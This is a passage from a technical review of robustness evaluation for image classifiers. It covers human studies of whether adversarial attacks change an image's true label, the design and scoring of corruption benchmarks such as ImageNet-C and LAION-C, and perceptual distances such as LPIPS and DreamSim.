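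A bound of 0.4 on digits equals 102/255, nearly 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks on strong classifiers often change an image's true label even within the smaller bound.

Under AutoAttack, their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly, a record at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, choosing among the ten classes and rating their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions as well.

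Bartoldson and colleagues had to decide when an image no longer fitted its label. They could have rejected only the images that nobody labelled correctly, but with ten classes, people sometimes guess right. If four raters guess at random, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

If one of the four raters choosing the original label were enough, about a third of completely unrecognisable images would pass as valid through random guessing. The researchers instead called an image valid if at least two raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. The chance of two or more correct random guesses is about 5%. The true rate of lucky passes is probably higher, because raters can rule out some labels, such as "truck" for a blurred animal.

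By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. One of these was a photograph of a horse that now looked like a dog. Most of the other invalid images showed nothing the raters could clearly identify.

The study also estimated how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. On average, the three human raters labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy would be

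$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

A separate analysis of how robustness grows with network size and training data predicted that scores would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. Its agreement with the earlier figure is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks that the researchers trained, and the earlier figure depends on an untested assumption about the other 7,371 images.

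Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

The count of 727 is uncertain because only three people took part, all from the research team and without special training for the task. GPT-4 labelled only 44% of the images correctly, but under the rule its answers could only help an image pass, so leaving it out could not have lowered the number of invalid images.

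Some images may also have been hard to read before the attack, so it may not have caused all 727 failures. The raters' accuracy averaged 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the originals.

The raters also saw only the images that the network got wrong. If an attack turned a horse into a dog and the network still answered "horse", the image counted as a success and nobody checked it. The correction therefore removed unfair penalties, but the resulting score of 79.49% may still count some wrong answers as correct.

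### Full-sized photographs at a larger bound

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether the kind of network that guides an attack affects what people see. They used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs. Four versions of ResNet50 guided the attacks, one ordinary and three trained on images attacked at L2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine groups.

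At an L2 bound of 30, attacks guided by the network trained at a bound of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. Attacks of the same size guided by the ordinary network had little effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, so brief viewing does not seem to explain them.

The 90% figure could mean only that the pictures no longer looked like anything in particular, not that they had changed class. Participants could not answer "none of these", and someone guessing at random among nine groups would miss the original group 89% of the time. A second experiment did show a change of class. Gaziv and colleagues picked a new group in advance for each photograph and used the network to alter the photograph towards that group. People chose the new group 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the new group, within the same bound,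 had no visible effect on people's choices.

A bound of 30 is large by the standards of the field. On their demonstration page, Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use L2 bounds of up to 3, and that two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 30 alters each value by about 20/255. The ImageNet leaderboard's L-infinity bound of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of at most

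$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{4}{255} \approx 6.1.$$

The experiment shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size, because people can still recognise the animals after random changes of up to 30. This does not mean that the leaderboard bound is too wide.

### Why a search for errors finds label-changing images

If the search in a worst-case test can reach an image that people would label differently from the original, even a classifier that agrees with people on every image showing a class will fail the test. All of that classifier's failures are then test images with the wrong label.

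Real classifiers also make genuine mistakes. An ordinary network makes them after faint changes that mean nothing to people, so an attack can succeed without altering what the picture shows. Training on attacked images removes many of these weaknesses. An attack then has to change features that the network still relies on, and these are more often features that people use too, such as the shape of a head or the outline of a wing. This would explain why Gaziv and colleagues found pictures that changed people's answers when they used robust networks, but not when they used ordinary ones.

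The share of mislabelled images among the failures therefore rises as classifiers improve. Let $m$ be the share of test images for which the search ends on a mislabelled image, and $g$ the share for which it ends on a genuine mistake. Mislabelled images then make up

$$\frac{m}{m+g}$$

of all failures. In the CIFAR-10 study, $m$ was 7.27% and $g$ was 19.02%, which gives 28%. If a better network made half as many genuine mistakes and $m$ stayed the same, the share would be 43%. With no genuine mistakes left, it would be 100%, and the network would still score only 92.73%. In practice, $m$ might grow as well, because a search that no longer finds a genuine mistake in an image may go on to find a label-changing version of it.

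But $m$ can also fall because the classifier is excessively invariant. Such a classifier, like the certified one for digits, keeps the original label when the class changes, so the search misses images whose class has changed. A low count of mislabelled failures can therefore mean either that the bound is safe or that the classifier ignores changes of class. To tell which, a tester needs images made without reference to the classifier, like those of Tramèr and colleagues.

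Adversarial training uses the same search to find images for the network to learn from. Bartoldson and colleagues showed an image of a horse that, after the ten-step attack commonly used in training, looked to people like either a horse or a dog. The network was still trained to label it a horse. Training on label-changing images can thus teach a network excessive invariance before it is tested.

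Random changes, as in an average-case test, rarely turn an image into a picture of a different animal, even when the norm bound allows many such pictures. An adversarial search finds them because it changes the features the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

A search also exploits faults specific to the classifier that guides it. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on pictures generated to make classifiers disagree. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on pictures made to separate it from another classifier, and 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made to separate the other three from one another. The image generator had no norm bound, but the result still suggests that human labels for pictures found by attacking one classifier are a poor guide to how another would perform under its own attack.

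### Human studies since 2025

There still seems to be no larger replication of the CIFAR-10 count. The nearest evidence is an informal demonstration at the same bound of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack on a classifier that combines predictions from many layers of one network. In November 2024, Fort showed a lecture audience two of the successful images, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience agreed with the classifier, seeing a road in the image that had originally shown a house and a mountain in the one that had shown the sea. Two chosen pictures can show that such cases exist at 8/255, but not how common they are.

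Fort's note also describes a simpler way for label-changing images to enter a test, through a mistake in the attack code. Another team had reported that its attack reduced this classifier's accuracy almost to zero. Their program ran for up to 20 rounds and limited each round's change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original photograph, so the changes added up to as much as 160/255. The team acknowledged the mistake. With the bound enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% for a stronger version of the classifier. Comparing each final image with its original would have caught the error.

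*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a larger survey, in which 330 people looked at bird photographs with changes of 1/255 to 8/255 and judged whether someone had altered each one. Their answers show whether people notice a change, but not whether they would name a different bird, because people can easily notice grain in a picture and still recognise the species.

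Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected far more labels, though their images were not norm-bounded. They used an image generator to make digits that one or more classifiers placed between two classes, such as 3 and 7. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People disagreed with one another on more than half of the images.

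This disagreement makes it harder to say that each image has one correct label. If six people out of ten read a 3 and four read a 7, a classifier that answers 7 has not clearly made a mistake, and a test that accepts only one of these labels partly measures chance. Classifiers trained only on standard digits are little help in finding such images. Wei and colleagues found that the uncertainty of one such classifier had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the disagreement among people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. After further training on the human answers, the correlation rose to 0.74, so a classifier can learn where people will disagree, but it needs their answers to do so.

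## Choosing image corruptions and setting their severity

A corruption test applies noise, blur or fog at preset strengths. Unlike a worst-case test, it does not search for the changes that most mislead the classifier, a search that can lead to images whose correct label has changed. Fog will hardly ever make a goldfinch look like a pineapple, but thick fog can hide the goldfinch. The main risk to labels is therefore that a corruption makes images unrecognisable, and this risk depends on which corruptions are chosen and how severe they are.

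### The corruptions in ImageNet-C

The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They chose 15 corruptions that cameras, weather or image processing can cause.

| Group | Corruption and typical cause |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a fast-moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
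| Weather | Snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, brightness (daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation (enlarging a small image), JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five severity levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich also added random variation where possible, so that each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. They fixed the list of corruptions so that researchers could not pick the ones that suited their own methods.

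Hendrycks and Dietterich relied on their choice of corruptions and severities to preserve the original labels, and did not check each image. This is reasonable for mild noise or blur, which adds nothing that looks like another class. It is less safe at the highest severities, which they described as "pulverizing".

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

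$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Suppose a classifier's error rates on fog are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and AlexNet's are 62%, 72%, 82%, 90% and 94%. The sums are 300 and 400, so the corruption error is 300/400, or 75%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error across all 15 corruption types.

A low mCE can simply mean that the classifier was more accurate to begin with. The relative version first subtracts each network's error on unaltered images. If that error is 24% for the classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the result is

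$$\frac{300 - 5 \times 24}{400 - 5 \times 44} = \frac{180}{180} = 100\%.$$

A classifier can make fewer mistakes than AlexNet on foggy images and still lose just as much accuracy because of the fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found this pattern in results averaged over several types of corruption. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100%. Its relative mCE, which uses the same scale but measures the increase in error from clean to corrupted images, was 105.0%.

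Unrecognisable images raise the lowest error a classifier can achieve. If one foggy image in five is unrecognisable and every classifier gets these images wrong, even one that gets the rest right has an error rate of 20%. AlexNet's average error rate in the example is 80%, so the lowest possible corruption error is 20/80, or 25%. The mCE alone does not show how high this minimum is.

### How training can fit a fixed list

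Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 corruptions, since this would make a classifier look more robust than it is. But Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that training on changes that merely resemble the corruptions has much the same effect. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by simple transformations, none of which was motion blur. Geometric transformations such as shifts, unlike colour changes, still made the networks much better at handling motion blur, because several shifted copies laid over one another look like a blur.

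They then tried all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations and used the internal features of a trained network to measure the distance between the altered training images and each corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. A few similar training images are enough to keep the error rate low. In one experiment, the error rate on impulse noise rose only when almost none of the training images contained that noise.

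Mintun and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to new corruptions. They built 30 and kept the 10 that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. The new set, called ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would perform about equally well on both sets, then compared training methods that alter the images.

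| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on the old list of corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new one. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, so some of its robustness was general. Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

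ImageNet-C-bar is also a fixed list, and researchers can tune their methods to it in the same way. Mintun and colleagues recommended reserving some corruptions for the final test, chosen to be unlike those used in development. Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied four extra corruptions for use during development, but these are too similar to the main 15 to show whether robustness extends to dissimilar corruptions.

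Training on web images can expose a network to the corruptions used to test it, even if nobody intends this. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images with noise, blur, weather effects and compression similar to those in ImageNet-C when they searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. For a network trained on such a collection, ImageNet-C may no longer be out-of-distribution, and a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the corruptions.

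### Choosing a broad list without repeats

In a 2019 study of adversarial and common changes, Laugros and colleagues proposed three requirements for a list of corruptions. The list should cover most of the changes seen in practice, each corruption should noticeably reduce accuracy, and no two should test the same weakness. From 17 candidates, they dropped JPEG compression and coarse rounding of pixel values, under which an ordinary network kept more than 97% of its accuracy, and kept only one of three noises and one of four blurs. The remaining ten included rotations, shifts and obstructions, all missing from ImageNet-C. The second requirement is questionable, because a corruption that is harmless to one network may harm another.

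The same team later turned the third requirement into a number. The overlapping score of Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, compares three copies of a network. Copy 0 learns from clean images only, copy 1 also learns from images with corruption 1, and copy 2 from images with corruption 2. Let $R^{j}_{c}$ be the share of its clean accuracy that copy $j$ keeps under corruption $c$. The score is

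$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{1}_{2} - R^{0}_{2}}{R^{2}_{2} - R^{0}_{2}} + \frac{R^{2}_{1} - R^{0}_{1}}{R^{1}_{1} - R^{0}_{1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The team's 2019 results for defocus blur (corruption 1) and zoom blur (corruption 2) give

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.94 - 0.80}{0.98 - 0.80} + \frac{0.89 - 0.61}{0.98 - 0.61}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

Training on one blur thus gives about three quarters of the protection that training on the other would. A score of 0 means that training on either corruption does not help with the other.

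In ImageNet-C, the noises, the blurs and pixelation overlap heavily. They make up 8 of the 15 corruptions, so they strongly influence the mean corruption error (mCE). Four training methods known for good ImageNet-C results lowered the average corruption error by 10 to 22 points on these eight, but by only 5 to 10 points on the other seven. Two other corruptions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square over part of it, had an overlap score of 0 with every corruption in ImageNet-C, and three of the four methods made networks less robust to both.

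Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used overlapping scores to sort 40 corruptions into six groups. Five groups had a clear theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour), and the sixth was mixed. They then drew thousands of lists of corruptions at random and checked how well each list predicted robustness on real photographs. The average correlations for ObjectNet, which shows objects rotated or against varied backgrounds, were as follows.

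| Corruptions in the list | Groups represented | Average correlation with ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.732 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.757 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.763 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.789 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.796 |

Six corruptions from six groups predicted almost as well as twelve from four. A designer with limited resources should therefore cover more groups before adding corruptions from groups already covered.

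Redundancy is still common in corruption tests. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examined 17 corruptions in another benchmark, model-vs-human, and found that some rank classifiers in much the same order. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises benchmarks for grouping corruptions by design rather than by how they arise when an image forms. Grouping by cause would make gaps easier to spot, but it would not remove overlap. Glass blur comes from frosted glass and defocus blur from poor focus, yet in the 2019 experiments a network trained on defocus blur handled glass blur as well as one trained on glass blur.

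### The same setting on different photographs

After choosing the corruptions, testers also have to decide how strong to make each one. They usually pick a few fixed settings and apply them to every photograph. But Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one.

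The same corruption severity can make one image unrecognisable and preserve the label of another. For example, a test might add 0.3 to every pixel value, capping the result at 1 (white). In a bright photograph, a gull with a value of 0.95 disappears against a cloud with a value of 0.85, because both values become 1. In a dark photograph, a cat at 0.15 on a sofa at 0.30 becomes easier to see, because their values rise to 0.45 and 0.60. The test scores both images against their original labels.

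### Visually-continuous corruption robustness

One remedy is to measure how much each picture has changed for a viewer and to sort the images by that amount. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, did this with visual information fidelity, or VIF. VIF estimates how much information a person could extract from the altered image, as a share of what the original offers. It splits both images into patterns of different sizes, treats the corruption as a mixture of fading and added noise, and adds more noise to represent the limits of human vision. The visual change is

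$$\Delta_v = \max\{0,\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}\}.$$

$\Delta_v$ is 0 when the picture has lost no information and 1 when it has lost all of it. If the change improves the picture, VIF exceeds 1 and $\Delta_v$ is set to 0. In one series of frosted photographs, the values were 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96.

To test a classifier, Shen and colleagues draw a photograph and a corruption setting at random, apply the corruption and measure $\Delta_v$. They repeat this 50,000 times for each corruption, sort the images into 40 bands of $\Delta_v$ and work out the classifier's accuracy in each band. A smooth curve $s(v)$ that can only fall is then fitted through these points. The robustness score is the area under the curve,

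$$\hat{\mathcal{R}} = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv.$$

This area gives every level of visual change equal weight regardless of how many images fall there, whereas an ordinary average gives more weight to levels with more images. A second version of the score measures whether the classifier gives the same answer before and after the corruption, which requires no labels.

Two indices compare the classifier's curve with a curve for people. Let $A^h$ and $A^m$ be the areas under the human and model curves, $A^{h>m}$ the area by which people lead where they are ahead, and $A^{m>h}$ the area by which the model leads elsewhere. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

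$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}.$$

Here is an invented example with five equal bands in place of smooth curves:

| Visual change | People | Model | People's lead | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
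| 0.8–1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average (area) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The HMRI is 1 − 0.10/0.80 = 0.875, and the MRSI is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03. An HMRI of 1 would mean the model did at least as well as people at every level. Each index counts only one side's lead, so the model's lead in the last band does not offset its deficit in the others.

### How 21 networks compared with people

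Shen and colleagues applied the method to 14 corruptions:

- four noises (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform)
- six blurs (glass, Gaussian, defocus, motion, median and a plain blur)
- brightness, frost, and two kinds of colour change

Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 classes. The participants gave about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for originals. The researchers then compared 21 networks with these results.

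They also measured how much of the range of visual change ImageNet-C covers. Its coverage ran from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness, while their own sets covered between 59% and 100%. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, which can change how networks rank. One network trained on stylised pictures scored higher than a related network on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but lower across the whole range.

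No network matched human accuracy across the full range, and the gaps were largest for blur. On Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people only when the visual change exceeded about 0.85. But at every level, those three were at least as likely as people to give the same answer before and after the noise was added. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, came closest to people overall.

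People responded similarly to all four types of noise, and to all types of blur except motion blur. Testers could therefore reuse human results from one type of noise for another, but they need to test networks on each type separately, because most networks came closer to human performance with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

A model can still be trained to fit a test that covers the whole range. After Shen and colleagues gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a little extra training on about 12,000 of their corrupted images, its HMRI for accuracy on glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77.

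A range that extends to the complete loss of visual information includes unrecognisable images. The HMRI partly accounts for this, because people do badly on those images too. But the MRSI gives a network credit for returning the original label on images where most people cannot see the object.

### Setting a severity limit from human accuracy

Testers can also use human accuracy curves to set the maximum severity of a corruption. In 2022, Hu and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 people whether pictures with one of eight corruptions showed a car. They sorted the pictures by how much the corruption had changed their appearance, smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find the amount of change at which accuracy fell significantly below its level on unaltered pictures.

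Suppose people correctly identify 95% of unaltered images and give 200 answers in each band of visual change. If corruption had no effect on accuracy, people would get 184 or fewer answers right in a given band less than 5% of the time, so a tester can treat a score that low as a significant drop.

| Visual change | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy | Significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 189 | 94.5% | No |
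| 0.7–0.8 | 187 | 93.5% | No |
| 0.8–0.9 | 178 | 89.0% | Yes |
| 0.9–1.0 | 120 | 60.0% | Yes |

A cautious tester would leave out any image with a visual change above 0.8, whatever setting produced it. The tester would drop the over-brightened gull but keep the brightened cat.

This cutoff depends on the number of answers as well as on what people can see. With 2,000 answers per band and the same percentages, the drop to 93.5% would also be significant, and the limit would fall to 0.7. To avoid this, a tester can decide in advance how large a drop matters.

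The limit also doesn't guarantee that every image below it is recognisable. In a yes-or-no task, someone who can't recognise an image still guesses right half the time. If a share $u$ of the images has become unrecognisable and the rest are as easy as before, accuracy is $0.95(1-u) + 0.5u$. A fall from 95% to 92% would then mean that about 7% of the images had become unrecognisable.

Hu and colleagues' limits for ImageNet photographs ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for defocus blur, with 0.91 for Gaussian noise. The limits differ between corruptions because $\Delta_v$ does not track recognisability exactly. They also differ between image collections. On the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 on ImageNet.

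ImageNet-C exceeded these limits for brightness but stopped short of them for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. It may go too far more often than this comparison suggests, because its classifiers must choose among 1,000 classes, and a blur that leaves a car recognisable as a car can still hide which type of car it is. Setting limits for a 1,000-class test would require testing people on classes that specific.

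Hu and colleagues required a network to be at least as accurate on pictures altered within the human limits as on unaltered ones. None of the 13 networks they tested met this requirement, but some of the shortfalls were tiny. For example, ResNet-50 missed by less than half a percentage point on Gaussian noise.

### Viewing time and geometric changes

People in both studies saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, a limit the researchers chose to make the comparison with networks fairer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the people who originally labelled the photographs could take as long as they needed. A labelling oracle should have no time limit either, because it has to determine whether the picture still shows its class, not whether someone can name it at a glance.

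Some evidence suggests that people do well without time pressure. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and gave six people unlimited time to choose among ten distinct classes. Average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the strongest pattern. But the study had no timed group, so we can't tell how much the extra time helped. In Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment, longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

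If short viewing does lower human accuracy, a severity limit based on that accuracy would be too strict. The test would lose some variety, but few of its labels would be wrong. People's true lead over networks would also be larger than measured. The objection therefore weakens claims that networks outperform people more than it weakens the evidence for the gaps that Shen and colleagues found.

VIF suits only the listed corruptions that amount to local fading and noise, so Shen and colleagues restricted their method to pixel-level corruptions. Rotations, shifts in position and changes of viewpoint need another measure, although people usually still recognise the objects easily. Researchers also use corrupted images to evaluate such measures. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, offer another way to increase a shift gradually.

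### Networks that match or exceed people

Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions for their LAION-C test because web-trained networks may already have encountered the ImageNet-C corruptions during training. They tested 58 networks and two general AI models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a laboratory, 19 people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities.

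| Distortion | Best network listed | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Patches from other pictures ("stickers") | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Picture redrawn in vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitches") | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
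| Mosaic of other pictures | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |

The best single network averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. In earlier comparisons, people did far better than networks. The people tested here also had 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds that Shen and colleagues allowed.

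Some of the lead probably comes from images whose class people can no longer recognise. The geometric shapes cover 62% of the object at the lowest severity and 93% at the highest, and the stickers cover 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that networks identify such images partly from the visible background. They also set the top severities so that either people or a reference network would do no better than guessing. A labelling oracle would call some of these images unrecognisable, but the test still marks a network correct for inferring the original label from, say, a patch of water.

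To check whether the test was solvable, Li and colleagues gave a network extra training on images with the same distortions, and its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images therefore still contain information about the class, but a network may be able to use information that people can't see. The lead on the checkerboard is easier to attribute to robustness, because that distortion changes brightness without covering the object.

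People and networks also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the images people got wrong and the images networks got wrong, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The values were between about 0.15 and 0.45.

Zimmerli and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with geometric patterns. Most of the five networks they compared with people lost much of their accuracy even with the faintest pattern, while people could still name the objects. The exception was a network with extra training on such patterns. They also compared 36 networks on six kinds of change, including ImageNet-C. Failure rates fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in network size. The two effects are hard to separate because larger networks also tended to have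 more training data.

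## Distances that separate label-preserving from label-changing perturbations

A tester can choose corruptions that seem unlikely to alter labels, but a worst-case search can end on any image in its allowed set, so it needs a constraint that also works for changes nobody has listed in advance. Researchers have looked for a measure that stays small for harmless changes of any size and grows large for changes towards another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure would already solve the classification task, so all the candidates are approximations. LPIPS and DreamSim estimate how similar two images look to people, and Projected Displacement estimates how far a change moves an image towards images of other classes.

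### Learning similarity from human judgements

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares two images through the features of a trained neural network, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Each layer $l$ of the network produces a grid of $H_l$ by $W_l$ positions with a list of features at each position. LPIPS rescales every list to length 1, compares the two images position by position, averages over the grid and adds up the layers:

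$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are the rescaled lists for the two images, and $w_l$ contains the feature weights. If the features at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered image, rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the alteration had instead halved both features to (1.5, 2), the rescaled lists would be identical and the difference would be 0.

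To test the measure and fit the weights, the researchers collected about 484,000 human judgements. For each one, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two altered versions of it, and chose the one closer to the original. Even without fitted weights, distances based on the network AlexNet agreed with 68.9% of these choices, compared with 63.2% for the L2 distance. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

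In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected human similarity judgments on whole images rather than patches. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three images, each set from a single prompt naming a category. For each set, people chose which of two images looked more like the third. *DreamSim* kept the 20,019 sets that had at least six judgments, all in agreement.

DreamSim joins the features of three large vision networks into one list $f(x)$ and measures the angle between the lists of two images:

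$$d(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Training adjusted the networks so that the picture people chose was closer by at least 0.05. On sets held back from training, DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time. Fu and colleagues had removed every set on which people disagreed, so this figure isn't comparable with the 68.9% for LPIPS.

### Bounding an attack with a perceptual distance

A perceptual distance can replace the norm in defining the allowed set, which then contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) did this with LPIPS in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted the set to contain all changes that people can't see, whether to colour, shape or individual pixels.

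Such a set is harder to search than a norm ball. It isn't convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed images can pass outside the set, and there is no simple formula for projecting an image back into it. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues developed replaces the strict limit with a penalty during the search. It looks for the image $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big),$$

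where $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$, an image at distance 0.6 pays a penalty of 1, so leaving the set only helps if it raises the lead by more than 1. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ to find an image that fools the classifier from inside the bound.

The LPIPS bound allowed much more varied changes than the norm bounds. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the classifier that best withstood the LPIPS attack had 72.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 2.4% under that attack. Its accuracy was 45.0% under an L-infinity attack and 51.3% under an attack that warps the image slightly. Almost every image that was vulnerable to L2 changes or warping was also vulnerable within the LPIPS bound.

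Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an attacked version for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. Across attacks and strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. These are averages over many images, so the distance may predict the visibility of a single change less well.

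An invisible change keeps the label, so requiring invisibility is reasonable for an attacker who must avoid notice. But this requirement also excludes fog, strong blur and other obvious changes that leave the object recognisable. Raising $\varepsilon$ to include them means changes are no longer guaranteed to be invisible, and the study did not test whether people thought a visible change had altered the class.

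### Why similarity does not settle the class

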